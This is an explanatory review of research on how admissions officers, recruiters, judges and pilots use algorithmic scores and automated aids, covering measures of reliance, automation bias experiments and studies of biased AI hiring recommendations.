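# How people use algorithmic scores and decision aids when judging individuals

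## Scores, files and the people who decide

An algorithmic decision aid gives a score, ranking or recommendation to someone who has to judge another person, but the human makes the decision. Recruiters, judges, admissions officers, loan officers and caseworkers all use such aids. Psychologists, economists, lawyers and computer scientists have studied how people respond to them, particularly whether they still examine the evidence about the individual or decide by the score alone.

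In the 2021–22 cycle, a selective American university gave its admissions officers one such aid. Beside each application, the officer saw a whole number from 1 to 10, where 10 marked the applicants whom a statistical model rated most likely to get in. Lee, Alvero and colleagues, who describe the aid in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), trained their models on the university's own decisions in earlier years. The number therefore estimated what the admissions office would do, not how well the applicant would do as a student. The models used school grades, class rank, courses, essays, activities, honours and some family and demographic details. The researchers did not have recommendation letters or school counsellors' reports, and they left out admission-test scores because the tests had become optional during the pandemic. Applications had risen at the same time, and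 the university wanted a rough signal to help officers direct their limited attention and avoid overlooking strong applicants. It set no cut-off, and no applicant moved forward or dropped out on the number alone.

The officer therefore had a score and a file. The file is the evidence about the person, such as grades, essays and letters in admissions, a CV and perhaps an interview in hiring, a criminal record in court, or case notes in child welfare. A reviewer is anyone who sees a score when making the decision, whatever their job title.

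### The forms a score takes

Most scores start as a probability. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, give the example of a model that estimates an arrested person's chance of reoffending at 65 per cent. To use the tool, someone has to choose a threshold for turning that figure into a band, such as high or low risk. Lowering the threshold places more people who would never have reoffended in the high band, while raising it misses more of those who will reoffend. Nobody can determine from statistics which error is worse, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice as one of values. A judge who reads "high risk" relies on that choice but cannot tell from the label where the threshold was set.

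The university's number was a different kind of band, which sorted applicants into tenths by their predicted chance of admission. The officer saw which tenth an applicant fell in but not the chance itself, and would have been badly wrong to read a 10 as near-certain admission. In the round that Lee and colleagues studied, the university admitted 5.44 per cent of its 19,545 applicants. Even if every place had gone to an applicant with a 10, only a little over half of the 10s would have got in.

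In hiring, the band may be a letter. Workday's *Concept*, a help page for the HiredScore recruiting software, lists four grades, from A for a candidate who meets or exceeds the job's basic requirements to D for one who does not meet them. According to Workday's *Wednesday, 5th August* (2026), a large language model has assigned the grade since August 2026 by checking each requirement against the CV, and the recruiter gets a plain-language explanation with the grade.

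Recruiters who search for candidates, instead of sifting applications, often see a ranking. *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* (Li, Lassiter and colleagues, 2021), based on interviews with 15 recruiters and human-resources staff, describes LinkedIn's search tool, which takes a query, a job posting or the profile of an ideal candidate and returns a ranked list. Recruiters learn less from a rank alone than from a band, because a rank gives the order of candidates but not how far apart they are.

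A score can also take the form of advice about what to do. The mildest form is a recommended action that the reviewer may follow or ignore. A default is stronger because it stands unless the reviewer changes it. A Kentucky bail reform, for example, gave judges a recommended default based on the defendant's risk score. The effort needed to override a recommendation also varies. Lee and colleagues mention research on a child welfare hotline where staff needed a supervisor's approval to go against the tool.

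Reviewers see these forms in many other offices. Virginia added a risk score to felony sentencing. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff who screen calls see a score for the family as they decide whether to pursue the case. Loan officers have used credit scores for decades. A benefits caseworker may see a score only as a flag on a claim that software has selected for checking.

### Why a person stays in the process

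In most such arrangements, the institution leaves the final decision to a trained person. Lee and colleagues set out the usual reasoning. A model can process recorded facts in bulk and with a consistency that people short of time often lack, while a person brings context and can consider evidence the model never received. Together they should do better than either alone, with the person catching the model's mistakes.

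Some reasons for having a human decide have nothing to do with accuracy. When sentencing, a judge weighs deterrence and retribution as well as the risk of another crime. An admissions office has several competing aims when it chooses a class. Even a perfect forecast would not settle either decision. The separate claim that people improve the forecasts themselves conflicts with one of the most consistent findings in social science.

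In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether a statistical rule or an expert using judgment predicts better when the possible outcomes are few and both have the same data, as Recht (2025) restates the question in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. Meehl concluded that the rule would do at least as well.

The oldest study he found used a crude rule. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess, working with the Illinois Parole Board, listed 21 factors such as age, type of offence and work history. He gave each man a point for every factor in his favour and added up the points. Then he compared the results with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. When Burgess's rule classed a man as unlikely to break parole, it was right 86 per cent of the time, against 85 and 80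 per cent for the psychiatrists. When it classed a man as a likely violator, it was right 51 per cent of the time, against 30 and 51 per cent. On each measure, the rule roughly matched the better psychiatrist and beat the other. It also classified every man, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain". Tools built in much the same way are still in use. The Public Safety Assessment, which American judges see before trial, adds up nine factors with whole-number weights.

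Two later counts reported by Recht also favour statistical prediction over expert judgement, though less heavily than is commonly believed. A 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues covered 136 predictions. The mechanical rule was ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46 per cent of them, the two sides were within about five points of each other in 48 per cent, and the experts were clearly ahead in fewer than 6 per cent. Ægisdóttir and colleagues looked at 48 predictions in 2006, of which 52 per cent favoured statistics, 38 per cent were roughly level and 10 per cent favoured the expert. The experts therefore at least roughly matched the statistical methods in about half of these comparisons, but rarely beat them.

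Recht argues that this outcome follows almost by definition from the terms of Meehl's contest. Both sides get the same recorded data about each person and are judged only on their average success. Everyone with identical data forms a group, and the event being forecast (a new offence, say) happens for a share *q* of that group. A forecaster who has only those data has no grounds for treating members differently, so they all get the same forecast *p*. A common penalty for bad forecasts is the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The average penalty over the group is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The best possible forecast is therefore the group's own rate, which a good statistical table estimates.

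The standard reply is that people can use information outside the recorded data. The usual example comes from Meehl himself. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly lower the forecast to nearly zero, while the table still gives 90 per cent.

Facts of this sort are private information, meaning evidence that the reviewer can see and the algorithm did not use. For the admissions officer, this includes the recommendation letters but not the essays, which the models used, although an officer may still get more out of an essay than a model did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the machine's prediction as a function of recorded facts alone. A judge's prediction depends on the same facts and on what they call unobservables, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. It also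 depends on noise, which covers cues with little or no bearing on the outcome, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. In a courtroom, the same observation may supply both an unobservable and noise, because a judge reads remorse largely from demeanour.

Suppose that 70 per cent of the people in a group reoffend. The table forecasts 0.7 for everyone and has an average penalty of 0.21. A reviewer reads the files, raises the forecast to 0.9 for half of the group and lowers it to 0.5 for the rest. An observer would see the same adjustments whether or not she had found something relevant, but their effect on the penalty would differ. If she has found something relevant, and the two halves reoffend at 90 and 50 per cent, the penalty falls to 0.17. If what she found is irrelevant and both halves reoffend at 70 per cent, it rises to 0.25.

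Scores are wrong often enough to leave room for real discoveries. In a systematic review of six pretrial risk tools, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the usual measure of discrimination ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. This means that when a defendant who went on to do what the tool was meant to predict was paired with one who did not, the tool gave the first defendant the higher score in roughly 64 to 73 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 by chance.

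Meehl accepted that clinicians sometimes spot a decisive fact that the table misses, such as a broken leg. But he wanted somebody to check how often a clinician had been right when he insisted that a case was different, and to ignore him if his record was worse than the table's. In Meehl's phrase, "always the actuary will have the final word". Recht accepts the arithmetic but resists the conclusion. He writes that doctors and judges often consider benefits that no table records, and that the person affected by a decision cares more about its effect on their own life than about the average. This is a fair objection to using averages as the only test, but it doesn't support a reviewer who wrongly claims to predict better than the table.

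Meehl's contest also differs from admissions work, because he set the expert against the formula, while a reviewer has the formula's answer on the screen. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people often confuse: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a person, and how seeing its output affects a person's decisions. The answers are independent. A tool might predict better than judges but change nothing in court because the judges disregard it. It might also make their decisions worse if they stop looking for facts that only they could have found.

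### What a reviewer can do with a score

Suppose an admissions officer receives an application with a low score of 3 and an outstanding recommendation letter. She can follow the score and reject the applicant, or ignore it and judge the rest of the application. She can also combine the two, lowering her expectations because of the score and raising them again because of the letter. Or she can use the score earlier, to decide whether to read the file closely. She is free to treat the next application differently.

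If the officer rejected the applicant because she read the letter and found it unconvincing, she agreed with the score. If she never opened the letter, she deferred to the score, meaning that she decided as it suggested without using the file to test it. The admissions record looks the same in both cases, so researchers have had to devise finer measures of reliance than a count of agreements. An override, a decision that departs from what the score suggests, can also happen for different reasons. The officer may have found a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the score doesn't take into account. She may also have acted on a hunch, or accepted the forecast but admitted the applicant for a reason that no forecast covers.

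The university intended its score to be used to ration attention, and Workday likewise suggests that recruiters with many candidates sort them by grade or filter for the ones to look at first. This use may settle more cases than open deference does, even though it looks like the most modest of the four. A recruiter with 400 applicants who reads the As and Bs carefully and never reaches the rest has rejected the others on their grades, without opening their CVs. The effect depends largely on which files the score sends people towards. A tool that flags a neglected application can get it a reading it would not otherwise have had.

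Researchers disagree about which of these things reviewers mostly do, and they hold four main views. The deference view is that reviewers rely on the score instead of examining the file themselves, a habit psychologists call automation bias, so the letter behind the 3 goes unread. The independence view is that experienced decision-makers keep their own judgment, as the officers at this university seem to have done in an experiment where the displayed number had little effect on who got in. The selective view is that reviewers follow a score when it fits what they already believed about a person or group, and discount it when it does not. The last view is that reviewers read more closely when they have an incentive to, so the officer opens the letter if missing it would have bad consequences for her.

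## How researchers tell reading a file from following a score

The easiest way to check what reviewers do with a score is to measure the agreement rate, which is the share of their decisions that match it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that eight reported this rate. However, researchers cannot tell from it which reviewers read the file.

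Suppose a tool recommends either an interview or a rejection for each of 100 applicants, and 10 of its recommendations are wrong. Reviewer A follows all 100 recommendations. Reviewer B reads the files and corrects six of the errors, but also overrides four sound recommendations. Reviewer C overrides ten recommendations at random, and so on average corrects one error and overrides nine sound recommendations. Each reviewer's number of correct decisions is 90, plus the errors corrected, minus the sound recommendations overridden.

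| Reviewer | Agreement with the score | Errors caught | Sound scores overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| B | 90% | 6 | 4 | 92 |
| C | 90% | about 1 | about 9 | about 82 |

A report that counts overrides does not distinguish B from C. If ten of the 100 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who agrees with 90 per cent of them could make anywhere from 80 correct decisions, by overriding ten sound recommendations, to 100, by overriding all ten errors. A's perfect agreement does not show whether A read any of the files.

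Researchers can tell B from C by counting correct decisions, and 16 of the 22 experiments measured accuracy. Outside the laboratory, researchers often have no right answer to check decisions against. An employer doesn't find out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, and in admissions there may be no single right answer. Accuracy also barely distinguishes A from B, because their counts differ by only two decisions, although one read the files and the other may have read nothing.

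### Asking for the decision twice

Most experimenters ask for each decision twice. The participant judges the case alone, then sees the advice and may revise the answer. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of their 22 studies. It lets researchers calculate a switch rate, the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice.

When the answer is a number, they can also calculate how far a person moved:

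weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a judge first puts a defendant's chance of reoffending at 40 per cent, sees a score of 60 per cent and settles on 45, the judge has moved 5 of the 20 points towards the score, so the weight of advice is 0.25. The weight is 0 if the judge doesn't move and 1 if the judge adopts the score. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the score, and it can be extreme when the two are close. A judge who starts at 59 and ends at 62 after seeing a score of 60 has a weight of 3.

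Neither measure shows whether the change was an improvement. A switch from a right answer to a wrong one counts the same as a switch from wrong to right. A person's estimate may also shift without changing their decision. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) discusses an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which online participants gave both a probability that a defendant would be rearrested and a yes-or-no prediction. The probabilities did not map uniformly onto the predictions, so a researcher who measured only one could not have reliably inferred the other.

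To find out whether people change their minds for the better, researchers can look at the cases in which the person and the advice started out on opposite sides. Raees and Papangelis describe two proportions, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the advice.
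- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person held firm.

Someone who always follows the advice scores 100 per cent on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, someone who never changes their answer scores the reverse, and someone who can recognise good advice scores well on both. These two proportions leave out cases where the person had already made the same mistake before seeing the wrong advice, because such cases don't show whether the advice had any influence. Older measures count them as over-reliance, along with every other acceptance of wrong advice.

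The procedure makes everyone examine the case before the score appears, which is a serious drawback when studying whether reviewers read files. A recruiter who would normally go straight to the grade has to look at the CV first. Weight of advice therefore measures how people balance a score against a judgment they have already formed, and is much weaker evidence of whether they would have formed one unprompted. Another possible limitation is that the participants in 20 of the 22 studies were lay people or crowd workers, many of them doing tasks unrelated to their expertise.

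### Following too often and following the wrong advice

Guo and colleagues argue that researchers often confuse two failings: accepting advice too often or too rarely, and accepting it about as often as one should but in the wrong cases. Their method separates the two by comparing participants with a hypothetical, perfectly rational decision-maker.

They begin with the reliance level, which is the probability that a person goes with the advice when it differs from her own first judgment:

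reliance level = Pr(final decision = advice | advice ≠ first judgment)

The rational decision-maker sees the case, the first judgment and the advice, and always chooses whichever of the two answers is more likely to be right. Her average payoff is *R*. Guo and colleagues then require her to accept advice exactly as often as the real participants did, but let her choose in which cases. Her payoff under this restriction is *R*′, and the participants' actual payoff is *P*. The reliance loss, *R* − *R*′, is the payoff lost by following advice too often or too rarely, and the discrimination loss, *R*′ − *P*, is the payoff lost by failing to tell good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that anyone could gain by combining the first judgment and the advice, compared with always following the one that is better overall.

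The three reviewers fit this scheme only loosely, since the example has no first judgments. But suppose a perfect reader of the files could get all 100 decisions right. Reviewer A loses ten decisions by accepting too many recommendations, because accepting all of them gives at most 90 correct decisions. B and C accept the right number of recommendations, but B loses eight decisions and C about 18 by accepting the wrong ones.

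The distinction can change how one interprets an experiment. Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The researchers suspected that explanations failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they agreed that participants had followed the advice more often than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the advice on the wrong questions. Trusting the AI less would have helped these participants little unless they also got better at spotting its mistakes.

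In another reanalysed experiment, by Lai and Tan, participants tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even the rational decision-maker gained little by considering a human opinion. Guo and colleagues conclude that the task was poorly suited to studying whether people and an AI do better together. The same caution applies to experiments on file-reading, because ignoring a file doesn't make a participant's judgments worse if the file contains nothing useful.

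Guo and colleagues assume that each person has made their own prediction and has looked at the advice. Those assumptions suit the experiments they examine, but they exclude the reviewer who never forms a view of the applicant. A large discrimination loss also doesn't show whether people picked the wrong cases because they skipped the evidence or because they misread it.

### Errors that only the file reveals

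A researcher who writes the files can put the right answer in them and make the score sometimes wrong. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues did this in *Check the box!* (2023) with a mock recruitment dashboard. Participants played human-resources professionals and chose five out of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The opening screen showed each applicant's suitability rating and a few keywords from the CV. Clicking on an applicant opened details of their education, work experience and personality, and from there participants could open a transcript of the applicant's conversation with a chatbot.

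Kupfer and colleagues planted three errors in the dashboard's ratings for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". The opening screen did not show these errors, so participants had to open the second level to check the ratings.

This design comes closer than the agreement rate to measuring verification, meaning the use of parts of the file that could show the score to be wrong. But participants could still choose correctly by luck. Five of the ten applicants for each job were suitable, so a participant who picked five names at random would have chosen two or three suitable applicants on average. A wrong choice is also ambiguous, since the participant may never have opened the relevant page, may have opened it and missed the problem, or may have noticed the problem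 and trusted the dashboard anyway.

The researcher also decides how often the score is wrong and how hard the mistakes are to see, and the results depend on both. Three errors in ten applicants is a high rate, and a participant who finds one early has good reason to look for more. A related design compares decisions made after correct advice with those made after incorrect advice. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, used this design in five personnel-selection experiments with 1,403 students and human-resources employees. Neither design is easy to use in real decisions, because an applicant could lose a job to a mistake the researcher planted.

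### Showing different scores for the same person

Lee and colleagues found a way round this problem in the admissions experiment. They wanted to know how much a decision changes when the reviewer sees a more favourable score for the same person, a quantity they call algorithmic sensitivity:

algorithmic sensitivity = E[*Y*(high) − *Y*(low)]

*Y* is 1 if the decision is favourable and 0 if it is not, and E is the average over all the people judged. If 40 per cent would be admitted with the higher score shown and 30 per cent with the lower one, the sensitivity is 0.10.

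Each applicant goes through an admissions round only once, so researchers can't observe how officers would decide on the same person with a higher and a lower score. Randomising the scores solves this, but deliberately giving some applicants a worse score would be unfair. Lee and colleagues instead built two models of the same design and trained them on slightly different sets of past applications. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of applicants. Officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. Among applicants whose two scores differed, the researchers could compare those shown with their higher score to those shown with their lower one.

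Researchers can use the method without knowing the right answer or having an initial judgment to compare against, and it works on professionals making real decisions. It also avoids mistaking agreement with a score for influence, an easy error with ordinary records. Admission rates at the university rose steadily with the displayed score, but they would have done so even if the officers had covered up the number, because the score was based on the same grades and essays that the officers read.

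The estimated sensitivity was close to zero. As Lee and colleagues point out, a null result like this could mean that the officers gave the score little weight, or that they gave it considerable weight but treated modest differences, such as that between a 6 and a 7, as meaningless. Changing a 3 to a 9 should make no difference if officers ignore the score, but could make a large one if they only discount small gaps.

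Applicants whose two scores differed widely could show whether readers were following the score, but the scores differed by six points or more on only about 220 of the 19,545 applications. The university admitted only a handful of those applicants. Across the whole sample, the experiment could rule out an average effect larger than about one percentage point but could not detect a smaller one.

An average can also hide reactions that cancel out. If half the officers moved their judgments towards the score and the other half moved theirs away from it by the same amount, the average sensitivity would be zero even though every officer had responded to the score.

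Sensitivity measures how much the score influences a decision, but it doesn't show how the officer used the file. An officer who reads every page and treats the score as one more piece of evidence will show some sensitivity, as she should if the score carries information. An officer who ignores both the score and the letters and decides by the name of the applicant's school will show none. So Lee and colleagues do not claim that their result proves the officers were checking the algorithm.

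### Clicks, minutes and eye movements

Other researchers record how people read a file, usually by measuring the time they spend on each part, the number of clicks and the pages they open. Kupfer and colleagues logged all three on their dashboard. Participants who did more at the dashboard's second level tended to choose better applicants, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49.

Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, used click records to reconstruct the order in which people looked at applicants. The paper appears to draw on the same experiment, because the 93 participants, the dashboard and the tasks all match. The two papers should therefore not count as independent evidence. Each participant filled two jobs, which gave 186 click paths. In 31 of these, or one in six, the participant never went beyond the opening screen. Thirteen people stayed on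 that screen for both jobs and five for the first job only. All 31 of these selections contained errors. In the other 155, the participant opened the details of at least one applicant.

The ranking also seems to have affected where people looked. Malin and colleagues recorded which applicant each participant viewed most often. It was the top-ranked applicant 36 times for the first job and 20 times for the second, while the applicants ranked eighth to tenth got less attention. Participants who spread their viewing evenly over the applicants selected fewer unqualified people. The relationship was modest, as a statistical model that included evenness and several other factors explained about 11 per cent of the variation in selection quality.

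Malin and colleagues treat the uneven attention as a sign that participants took the AI's ranking as a default. The design does not establish this, because every group saw a ranked list. People may open whatever comes first, a tendency known as position bias. *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (Fabris, Rus and colleagues, 2025) studies this bias in recruitment software. Repeated visits to the top applicant might also be a sign of scrutiny. And nine in ten participants were full-time students, working in a university computer room with at most ten minutes per job.

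Researchers can observe professionals using working systems. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studies gender bias at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters first see a slate of candidates recommended by an algorithm. They can choose from the slate and add people through a manual search, or skip the recommendations and search from the start. Because these stages are separate, researchers can see what recruiters add to the algorithm's suggestions. When a recruiter finds a candidate by manual search, researchers know she looked beyond the slate, but not how closely she examined the people on it.

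Eye tracking could in principle show whether a reviewer ever looked at the line that contradicts the score. Few studies have tried this with people who judge applicants while a score is in view, and the closest recent ones used different setups. In *We choose this CV because we choose diversity*, a Swedish study from 2024, participants had five minutes to rate ten CVs from 1 to 7 while researchers tracked their eyes. They were told that the candidates had been preselected, but they saw no algorithmic scores. *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026) combines eye tracking with AI hiring, but it tracked the eyes of people being interviewed by an on-screen avatar. The webcam system was accurate to about 100 to 125 pixels, which is enough to distinguish the avatar's face from its body but could cover several lines of text on a CV.

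Even a perfect record of where a recruiter looked would not show how she used the information. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people sometimes check the necessary information and still follow the wrong advice. A recruiter might open a CV just to look for support for a high grade, or she might have made up her mind before opening it. She might also see that a licence is missing and assume that the software had taken it into account. Reading time is also an unreliable guide, since an experienced recruiter can spot the missing licence in seconds while a novice can read for minutes and miss it.

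A researcher can test whether the file affects the decision by keeping the score fixed and changing the file. Some reviewers would see an applicant with a score of 3 and an outstanding letter, and others would see the same applicant and score with a weak letter. If both groups admitted the applicant equally often, the letter had no detectable effect on average, even if the reviewers spent a long time reading it.

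## The view that the score replaces the reader's own examination

The deference view rests on research into automation bias. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, defined it as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively seeking and weighing information. This does little visible harm while the cues are right, but leads to mistakes when a cue is wrong or missing. A recruiter makes a commission error if she relies on an A grade and invites a candidate whose CV shows he lacks the required licence. A caseworker makes an omission error if she overlooks a false statement in a benefits claim because the software did not flag the claim.

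### Flying with and without an aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each completed eight trials of just over eight minutes. Their main job was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. These events happened 100 times over the eight trials.

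Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid might miss an event or give a wrong instruction, but said that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid gave correct prompts for 88 events, no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for the other six. The gauges, the map and the aid's messages were all on one screen, so the students could check the aid at a glance.

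Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, or 41 per cent. Students without it missed 0.18 of them, or 3 per cent. Those with the aid also followed, on average, 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 per cent. Only one of these students followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a report on the published paper that includes an interview with Skitka, gives the same three percentages.

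When Skitka asked the students afterwards how often the aid's instructions had been right, their average estimate was 82 per cent; the true figure was 94. They underrated the aid and still failed to check it, so blind faith in it doesn't explain these errors. The students who followed more wrong instructions tended to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task (a correlation of 0.66) and that it made their responses more accurate (0.59). They answered these questions after the trials, so they may have formed the beliefs to account for what they had already done.

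The aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. Aided students gave about eleven more correct responses on events with correct prompts, but about two fewer on unprompted events and about four fewer on events with wrong instructions. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the unaided participants outperformed the aided ones, which fits the events on which the aid failed but not the totals in Skitka's report.

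These figures also allow a rough estimate of how accurate such an aid must be. Each correct prompt added about 0.13 of a correct response, and each failure removed about 0.52, four times as much. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate aid, they would do better without it once it failed on more than about one event in five. In practice, they might grow warier as failures mounted. In Skitka's data, the students who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions followed fewer of them.

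In another experiment in the report, 144 students worked either alone or in pairs, with a co-pilot who helped monitor the screen while doing multiplication problems. On average, they followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Skitka found no significant improvement from adding the co-pilot, displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction, or telling participants in training that they must verify. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 under the ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors. With only 48 pairs and 48 people working alone, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the co-pilot.

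Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway, although they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The simulation had no comparison group, because every pilot had the warning system. In a separate study that Aviation Today mentions, 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of crews using paper checklists.

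### Why people stop checking

In her interview with Aviation Today, Skitka suggested several reasons why people check less when they have an aid. People generally take the easiest route to an answer, and following an aid is easier than scanning the instruments. They also put in less effort when they share a task, and they may treat a computer as a teammate. Some see the computer as an authority that knows more than they do.

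These explanations leave open whether people who follow a wrong cue fail to look at the contrary evidence or see it and discount it. Getting reviewers to open the file would help prevent the error only if they are failing to look.

Skitka tried to separate the two with written scenarios. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group had no preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source was said to be more reliable. A similar study of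 69 students, with a faulty car instead of a plane, gave an average of −0.01.

Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulator followed wrong instructions because they failed to check the gauges. She reasoned that if they had been discounting the gauges, they should have done so in the scenarios too. The inference is reasonable but indirect. The scenarios presented the two sources together and gave the reliability of each, which makes comparing them much easier than in a cockpit or an office. Skitka also raises another possible explanation. In the simulator, the aid's wrong instructions always called for action, while the gauges usually implied doing nothing, so some of the errors could have come from a preference for action. That preference would matter less to a reviewer, who must decide on the applicant whatever the score.

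In a 2010 review of research on automation, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave a broader account, explaining automation bias by how people divide their attention. People with several things to do, experts as well as novices, shift their attention away from whatever the aid already covers. This is often sensible, since checking a reliable aid takes attention from other tasks. But a person can also look at evidence that contradicts the aid without taking it in, because she is thinking about another task.

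Research on pilots hints at this. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that, after simulated flights, airline pilots were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. They also found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance made fewer errors, although deliberately making pilots accountable had no significant effect. In the same way, a recruiter reading the CV of a candidate graded A could expect a valid licence and overlook the expiry date.

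### How far the cockpit resembles an office

The flight experiments may understate the problem for people who judge other people. The students skipped a check that took a second, whereas a reviewer may need several minutes to read each of a hundred files. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine may soon find out, but a recruiter who rejects a good applicant because of a bad grade usually never does, so she has little chance to learn when the grades are unreliable.

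In other respects the comparison exaggerates it. The joystick task drew the students' attention away from the gauges, while reading files is a large part of a reviewer's job. More importantly, the students knew the gauges were always right, so they could tell from a gauge that an instruction was wrong. A reviewer who reads an outstanding recommendation letter cannot be as sure that a low score is wrong.

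The accuracy lost by relying on an aid differs too. Without the aid, the students responded to 97 per cent of the six events it missed, so they gave up a very good source of information when they stopped looking. Few people can forecast reoffending or job performance nearly as well from a file. A judge who defers to a risk score might lose little accuracy, or even gain some, while still failing to examine the defendant's case.

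### Choosing between equally qualified candidates

One of the largest hiring experiments tested whether people reproduce a bias in the recommendations they see. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 575 people in the United States through the research platform Prolific and analysed data from 528. Participants screened CVs for eight well-paid occupations, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner, and eight poorly paid ones, such as housekeeper and usher.

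In each trial, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to go forward. Four candidates were qualified. Two were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All were men, and the CVs signalled race through names and membership of student and ethnic associations. The researchers had 40 other people rate the work histories beforehand and used the four with the most similar ratings for each job. The fifth candidate had a work history written for a different occupation.

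Every participant did four trials. The first had no recommendations. The other three, in random order, had recommendations that the researchers presented as coming from an AI but had set themselves:

- The neutral AI recommended one White and one non-White candidate.
- The moderately biased AI favoured one group about as often as real language models had favoured White candidates in the researchers' tests, which was between 61 and 84 per cent of the time, depending on the job and the groups.
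- The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate. Participants did not know that the study was about bias. The researchers said only that they were testing whether the AI's recommendations resembled people's and made the work more efficient.

Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other. Wilson and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the probability that the majority was White:

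| AI recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One White, one non-White | 49% | 54% |
| Usually favouring White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| White candidates only | 90% | 85% |
| Usually favouring non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Non-White candidates only | 9% | 14% |

Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, people showed no significant preference for either group. With biased recommendations, their choices shifted strongly towards whichever group the AI favoured. Under moderate bias, they favoured White candidates at a rate not significantly different from the AI's. Under severe bias, they mostly followed the AI but went against it in roughly 10 to 15 per cent of trials.

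Even people with a low opinion of the recommendations followed them to some extent. Those who later called the recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates for a well-paid job when the AI recommended only non-White candidates than when there was no AI. Hiring experience and familiarity with AI in recruitment made no detectable difference. These comparisons were exploratory, so later experiments would need to confirm them.

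Participants also took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task intended to measure unconscious links, in this case between race and social status. Taking the test before the screening instead of after it seemed to shift choices against the usual stereotypes by about 13 per cent. The interaction between task order and job status was statistically significant, but none of the follow-up comparisons between particular conditions was. The test scores did not help to predict people's choices.

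The main result is strong evidence that a biased recommendation can change who gets an interview, but much weaker evidence that people left the CVs unread, because the researchers deliberately made the four qualified candidates alike. Suppose a participant reads every CV carefully, finds all four men equally suitable and has to drop one. The AI has recommended two of them, and with no other information to break the tie, she keeps those two and drops one of the others. Her choice looks exactly like that of someone who read nothing. Even a participant who thinks the AI is poor loses nothing by using it this way if the alternative is tossing a coin.

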